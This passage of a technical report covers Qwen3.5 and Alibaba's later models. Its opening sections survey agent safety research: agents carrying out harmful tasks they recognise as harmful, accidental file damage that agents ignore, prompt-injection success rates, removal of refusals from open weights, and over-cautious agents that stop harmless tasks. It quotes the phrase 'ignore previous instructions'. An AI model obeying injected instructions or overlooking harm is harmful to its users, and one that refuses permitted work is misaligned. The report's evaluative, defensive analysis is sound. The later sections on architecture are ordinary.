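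Failure to recognise harm may not be the main cause either. When researchers asked GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an agent trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge the requests, it recognised 68.8% of them as harmful. It never refused the same requests when they were given as tasks, so recognising harm apparently had little influence on its actions.

### Accidental damage

No published test appears to measure how often Qwen3.5 causes damage by mistake, but the conditions for such mistakes are common. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), about a program that gives a model access to files and other tools, argues that mistakes are especially likely when instructions are vague, part of the interface is hidden or the task has many dependent steps. "Help me organize my desktop", for example, is a vague instruction.

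*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents that handle files. Overwriting and other writes accounted for 44%, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Because these are collected reports, they don't measure how often such problems occur.

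Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured harm under innocent instructions more systematically in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, using 300 desktop tasks. Some tasks involve traps such as phishing pages. In others, the task itself is dangerous, such as forwarding a document that happens to contain passwords. Most of the agents did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on over 90% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on 73.0%. Claude's average rate for a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from about 24%, if it did harm only once on each of those tasks, to 73%, if it did harm in all three attempts. The test did not include Qwen3.5.

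*SEAM* (2026) tests later Qwen models on dangers that become clear only when an agent connects information from different screens. Qwen3.8-Max took the harmful action in 91.6% of cases without thinking mode and in 47.3% with it. When a sentence stated the danger outright, the rates fell to 10.9% and 1.6%. The model could evidently use a warning but often failed to work out the danger for itself.

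Reasoning doesn't always make an agent safer, though. In the injection test by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was misled in 57.9% of runs with reasoning and 51.2% without it. The difference could be due to chance, or a model that reasons about an injected instruction may find a way to fit it into the user's task.

### Defences and their costs

Chen and colleagues tried two defences on Qwen3.5. The first prompted the model to treat content in apps as untrusted. The second added a scanner for injected instructions and a check before risky actions.

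| Defence | Attack success rate | Attack resisted and task completed | Attack resisted but task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6% | 58 | 2 |
| warning in the prompt | 37.0% | 60 | 20 |
| warning, scanner and check | 35.7% | 57 | 24 |

The warning prevented many attacks, but most of those runs then stalled instead of finishing the user's task. Stalling is still much better than leaking a password. The extra layers added almost no protection, because the scanner worked best on blunt commands such as "ignore previous instructions" and most of the injected text looked like normal app content. Screening out odd-looking content would not solve the problem either, because Guo and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how realistic an altered screenshot looked and whether the attack worked.

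A stricter gate worked far better for an agent that uses software tools. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a set of policy rules cut attack success to 0% in its tests. In ordinary use, the gate sent 0.89% of tool calls for review and blocked 0.11%. Such a gate would be harder to build for a screen agent. A tool call can name the file or recipient, but Qwen3.5 may output only a click at (560, 560). The gate would then have to infer the click's effect from the screenshot.

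**Confirmation before irreversible steps.** The agent in *Qwen-CUA*'s Chrome extension asks for approval before important steps, but the Qwen team did not measure how much harm this prevents. Confirmation would be more dependable if the scaffold enforced it rather than the model, because a model that has accepted an attacker's goal may not ask. Approval requests also take up the user's attention, and someone who gets dozens of them will probably stop reading them.

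**Restricted accounts and isolated machines** limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make the model harder to mislead. An agent using an account with no saved payment card cannot spend much, but it also cannot make purchases the user wants. A virtual machine protects the files on the user's computer, and the user can restore the virtual machine from an earlier copy. But it does not protect an email account that is logged in inside it, and restoring it cannot undo a sent message or a leaked password. None of the tests here measured the effect of either precaution on Qwen3.5.

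**Training.** *Qwen-CUA* includes results on RedTeamCUA, a test that places injected instructions in a file-sharing service, a chat program and a forum:

| Model | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 36.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen-CUA | 16.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% | 80.7% |

Attacks misled Qwen-CUA less than half as often as they misled Qwen3.7, and Qwen-CUA completed slightly more tasks. The improvement varied by application. In the chat program, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 32.6% of the tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent failed at the task. In the file-sharing service, where it completed 94.8% of the tasks, 27.1% of attacks succeeded.

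Chen and colleagues suggest that the weakness is structural and may not diminish as models become more capable. The Claude Opus 4.8 result shows that a developer can greatly reduce it while keeping the model useful, at least against known attacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that attacks keep changing and that any benchmark covers only some of them.

Models can also be too cautious. In *SEAM*, Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8% to 32.5% of harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol did better at its low reasoning setting. It took a harmful action in 3.6% of dangerous cases and completed 83.6% of harmless tasks.

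### What open weights change

Anyone with the hardware can test Qwen3.5 against new attacks, train it to resist them and keep using the same version afterwards. They can also examine its neurons. Sun and colleagues found that neurons associated with safety were much less active when a model was asked to carry out a harmful request than when it was asked to judge it. Strengthening those neurons restored refusals with little extra computation. Customers who can reach a model only through a hosted service cannot make this kind of change.

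The same access lets people remove refusals. The vendor Interfaze already lists a modified 9-billion-parameter version labelled "uncensored", *Qwen3.5 9B Claude 4.6 HighIQ THINKING HERETIC UNCENSORED*. Alibaba cannot recall the weights, and when someone runs them privately, no provider can detect abuse and close the account. That person also controls the system prompt and the output.

Removing Qwen3.5's refusals would change little for phone tasks, because it already refuses so rarely. Sun and colleagues got their results through Alibaba's official service, so the hosted version was hardly stricter. The large model is also too slow to be well suited to mass abuse. Qwen3.5-Plus cost only about 1.4 cents per task but took 508 seconds on average, while a person needed 78. Small open models trained for screen use are probably the more immediate concern. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B took 58 seconds per task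 on a single consumer GPU and completed 39 of 50 harmful tasks on a real phone.

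## April to December 2026: how Alibaba's later models changed the design

Alibaba followed Qwen3.5 with Qwen3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 4 in nine months, and promoted them mostly for coding and office work. The two main changes for video were sound, which Qwen3.5-Omni added in April, and sparse attention, which Alibaba described in August and used in Qwen4.

### Sound and frames in Qwen3.5-Omni

In Omni, a part called the Thinker takes in text, images, video and sound and writes text, and a part called the Talker produces speech. Only the Thinker matters for understanding video. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the model was trained on more than 100 million hours of video with sound.

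The software converts a soundtrack into a spectrogram, which records the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then shortens the spectrogram sixteenfold, so each audio token covers 160 milliseconds. At 6.25 tokens per second, the sound of a two-hour film takes up 45,000 tokens, or about 17% of Omni's context window of roughly 256,000.

Omni uses the same 160-millisecond unit to align sound with pictures. Each audio token advances the time coordinate by one, and each frame gets the coordinate for its moment in the video. If a dog barks 12 seconds into a clip, the bark begins at time position 75 (12 ÷ 0.16) and a frame from that moment gets the same position, so the model can connect the sound with the dog's open mouth. The software interleaves the audio and visual tokens in one sequence and writes the time in seconds before each group of frames.

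Qwen3-VL had replaced clock-based positions with written timestamps. Omni uses both, probably because timestamps alone are too coarse to match a sound to a frame.

The Qwen team added sound to Omni much as it had added vision to Qwen3-VL, although it calls Omni's pretraining natively omnimodal. It started from Qwen3.5's trained language model and vision encoder, attached the audio encoder, and at first kept the language model fixed. It then trained everything together on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly 46% of them audio, 22% images, 21% text and 10% video with or without sound.

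The team compares Omni-Plus, the larger version, with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which appears to be Qwen3.5-Plus with thinking mode off. The last column has Alibaba's launch scores for Qwen3.5 with thinking mode on.

| Benchmark (no sound) | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 68.6 | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| MLVU | 85.1 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Video-MME without subtitles | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
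| MVBench | 76.7 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| MMVU | 67.1 | 67.5 | 75.4 |

Omni-Plus beats the non-thinking Qwen3.5 on all five. The team takes this as a sign that training on video and sound together helps. That may be true, but Omni was also trained on trillions of extra tokens, so the sound could have contributed little.

On LVBench (the first column), Qwen3.5 leads Qwen3-VL by 11.9 points with thinking mode on, but by less than a point with it off (68.6 against 67.7). Thinking mode raised Qwen3.5's score by 7 points and lowered Qwen3-VL's by 4, so Alibaba seems to have improved the model's reasoning about long videos much more than its perception of them. Different frame settings could account for some of the difference.

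When Omni-Plus can use the soundtrack, its Video-MME score rises from 81.9 to 83.7, or about 49 more correct answers out of 2,700. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89.0 with sound. On the five tests with written questions about videos with sound, Omni-Plus leads Gemini on one and trails on four, by 0.6 to 5.3 points, so the team's description of Omni as level with Gemini in audio-visual understanding is generous.

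Omni's stated limit of 400 seconds of video applies to frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, one per second. If Omni pairs frames as Qwen3.5 does, those 400 frames take about 176,000 tokens. The limit can't be absolute, because LVBench's videos average 68 minutes. For longer videos, the model presumably gets smaller or fewer frames. The team reports no tests of screen control.

### Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8: mostly the same design

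The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the same size as the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A copy of its model card on Hugging Face lists three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, as in Qwen3.5. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the same context window as the earlier model. Any difference in ability between the two models should therefore come from data and training.

On video, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B looks at most modestly better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its Video-MME score in *WeMM-Video* was about a point below that of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had trailed the large model by only about 1 to 4 points on MLVU and LVBench.

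Qwen3.6's model card highlights better coding and an option to keep the model's reasoning from earlier messages. Alibaba presents this option as an aid to software development, but it could also help screen agents recall details from deleted screenshots, as Qwen-CUA's scaffold does.

With Qwen3.7, Alibaba offered separate models for text-only and multimodal work. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba recommended the closed Max model for text-only work and released a preview of a multimodal model, Qwen3.7-Plus, alongside it. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 73.3 on OSWorld-Verified in XLANG Lab's official run, 11 points above the figure Alibaba reported for Qwen3.5.

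Two models of the same size allow a fairer comparison of screen skills. In *OS-Wizard*'s tests in scientific programs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 36 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, both without specialised training. *Jet-QSparse* (2026), a paper on faster attention, lists the same three-to-one mix of layers for Qwen3.8-27B as Qwen3.5 used, so better data and training probably explain most of the gain. This is the clearest sign that Alibaba's later general models became better at operating software, although it comes from only one specialised benchmark.

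Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, is about six times as large as Qwen3.5. The Decoder reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba says it built the model from Qwen3.5, which could mean that it reused the weights or only the design. The article describes the same joint training on text and images and nearly the same attention design.

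The main visual change was in reinforcement learning, where Alibaba trained the model to check its own work by looking at it, for example by rendering a web page it had written. The reward system judged the rendered images as well as the code. On Vision Arena, where people vote between two models' answers to questions about images, Qwen3.8-Max entered in second place with a rating of 1,301, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,315. With that gap, Qwen3.8-Max should win about 48% of their direct comparisons. The votes measure which answers people prefer, so they are weak evidence of how well the model understands two-hour videos or operates screens.

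Only customers of Alibaba's service get that visual ability. The downloadable weights of Qwen3.8-Max handle only text and lack the million-token context window, while the weights of Qwen3.8-27B are complete.

### How sparse attention works

Even with DeltaNet layers, comparisons between tokens account for most of Qwen3.5's arithmetic on a full-length input. At a million tokens, comparing tokens in the remaining full-attention layers would take almost 250 billion operations per token, about seven times as many as applying the model's active parameters.

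The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a replacement called Qwen Sparse Attention, or QSA. The team used it in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The DeltaNet layers stay, and QSA replaces every full-attention layer. For each new token, a QSA layer works as follows:

1. A small network called the indexer has already divided the earlier tokens into blocks of four and averaged each block's keys into one. These keys are separate from the ones that attention uses.
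2. The indexer compares the new token with each block. With four query vectors q₁ to q₄ and a block key k, the score is the sum of max(0, qᵢ · k) over the four queries.
3. The layer selects the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens. It also includes up to three recent tokens that don't yet fill a block.
4. Ordinary attention runs on the selected tokens and ignores the rest.

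At a million tokens, the indexer makes 250,000 lightweight comparisons, and the layer's heavier computation uses only 0.2% of the input. The layer keeps the other tokens available, because each QSA layer makes a new selection for every token. The server therefore still has to store keys and values for the whole input, so QSA reduces computation and memory traffic but not storage.

The indexer could miss important tokens, so the team first trained it alone, on about 2 billion tokens, to predict where full attention would focus. The target for each block was the strongest attention that any of its four tokens received, so that an important token would still count if the other three received little attention. The team then trained the whole model with QSA on another 200 billion tokens, in sequences of 256,000.

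At a million tokens, QSA made the attention layers 7.6 times as fast at processing input and 4.9 times as fast at generating output. The whole model speeds up by less, because these figures leave out the DeltaNet layers and the experts. The gains begin at around 64,000 tokens. A screen agent that keeps 20 desktop screenshots has only about 41,000 visual tokens in its input, so QSA may not make it noticeably faster.

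The team also measured accuracy with MRCR, a test that hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one:

| Length of text | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| 256,000 tokens | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| 512,000 tokens | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 million tokens | 20.7 | 26.4 |

QSA lowers scores by about a point at the shorter lengths and raises them at the longer ones, perhaps because fewer irrelevant tokens compete for attention. The more important result for video is that scores collapse beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of the training sequences, with either kind of attention. On RULER, an easier set of retrieval tests, the QSA model still scores 93.0 between 512,000 and a million tokens. A model can therefore do well on simple searches at a length where it usually fails to tell similar items apart. A question about what a character carried on the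 third of eight visits to a house is closer to MRCR.

Both tests use text, and the paper's experiments with QSA include no images or video. If a block holds four neighbouring visual tokens from one row, it covers a strip of 128 by 32 pixels in a pair of frames. A small object in that strip would share an averaged key with whatever is beside it, which could make the object harder for the indexer to find.

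### Qwen4 and a two-hour film

Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, combines Gated DeltaNet with QSA (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*). It has 2.4 trillion parameters, like Qwen3.8-Max, but only 71 billion are active. It accepts up to a million tokens of text, images and video (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

The first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed in early December. TechNode also describes a mix of linear and sparse attention (DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention) and a native context window of more than a million tokens. Qwen's model page lists 57 billion parameters. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, divides these into 35 billion for the language model, 2 billion for multi-token prediction and 20 billion for n-gram embeddings, which are tables of vectors for short runs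 of tokens. These tables probably do little for video, because pictures have no entries in a text vocabulary.

The next table shows how the longer window could affect the processing of a two-hour film. It assumes one frame per second, nine tokens per timestamp, 32,768 tokens for the answer, and visual tokens the same size as Qwen3.5's.

| | Qwen3.5, native window | Qwen4, one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
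| Tokens in the window per second of film | 36 | 139 |
| Visual tokens per second, after timestamps and answer | 27 | 130 |
| Approximate frame size | 316 × 178 | 688 × 387 |
| Height of a subtitle 50 pixels tall in the original | 8 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Height of phone text 20 pixels tall in the original | 3 pixels | 7 pixels |

Subtitles become easy to read, and a text message on a character's phone might be barely legible. Qwen3.5 can reach about the same sharpness if the user extends its context window with YaRN, but Qwen4 doesn't need the extension and so avoids the penalty on short inputs.

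If Qwen4 kept the limit of 2,048 tokens, each selection could cover about 16 seconds' worth of the film's visual tokens, gathered from any number of scenes. That is plenty to find a licence plate. Counting door slams or following a change in someone's mood would depend more on the DeltaNet stores and on the model making many different selections while it reasons.

Customers of the hosted service may not get the extra detail. Alibaba Cloud's API reference, which also covers Qwen4, lists a limit on the total pixels in each video. If that limit applies to Qwen4, a two-hour film gets at most about 32 visual tokens per second, however large the context window is. People who run the open model can choose their own limit.

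Long screen tasks would benefit more directly. Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0, and Qwen4's native window could hold every screenshot from a task of that length in about 447,000 tokens. Given the MRCR results, it is uncertain whether the model would find the right screenshot among so many similar ones.

It is too early to say how much Qwen4 improves video understanding in practice. 智东西 calls the 35B model's video results strong but gives no score. When the site tested the model's vision, the model turned a news photograph of a man surrounded by reporters into a cartoon animation. It kept the layout and relationships between the people but simplified the faces and cameras.

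### Where Qwen3.5 stands in December 2026

Most of Qwen3.5's design survives in Qwen4:

| | Qwen3.5 | Qwen4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | text, images, video | text, images, video |
| Multimodality | "native" (early fusion) | "native", according to 智东西 |
| Layers with a fixed store | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet in Qwen4-Max |
| Layers that look up single tokens | full attention | sparse attention |
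| Native window | 262,144 tokens | about a million or more |
| Weights of the largest model | open | closed |

The Qwen team has also published better evidence for the DeltaNet layers than it had in February. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares two 25-billion-parameter models based on the Qwen3.5 design, one with the three-to-one mix and one with full attention throughout. Over nine text benchmarks, the mixed model averaged 53.8 and the full-attention model averaged 49.9.

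As a general model, Qwen3.5 is no longer efficient for its size. Before post-training, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats it on 8 of 14 text benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the rest, with about a third of the active parameters and a ninth of the training computation. Qwen4-35B-A3B beats the post-trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6 of 12 tests, so it may well match the much larger Qwen3.5 on a lot of ordinary work, though the two comparisons use different tests.

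Artificial Analysis's index can't be used to settle the question, because its scale evidently changed between August and December. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August and 20 in December, so Qwen3.5's score of 45 from early in the year isn't comparable with Qwen4-35B-A3B's 25 in December.

Qwen4-35B-A3B is also much cheaper to use, at 0.4 yuan per million input tokens. If an agent keeps up to 20 screenshots at a time, the screenshots for a 50-step desktop task would cost about 0.55 yuan, compared with 1.7 yuan with Qwen3.5. Input that the server has already processed costs 0.02 yuan per million tokens. A compressed version of the model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, while the smallest version of Qwen3.5 that Willison listed needs 94 gigabytes.

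Qwen3.5 is apparently still the largest general-purpose Qwen model that outsiders can download with vision included, because Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights and removed vision from the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max.
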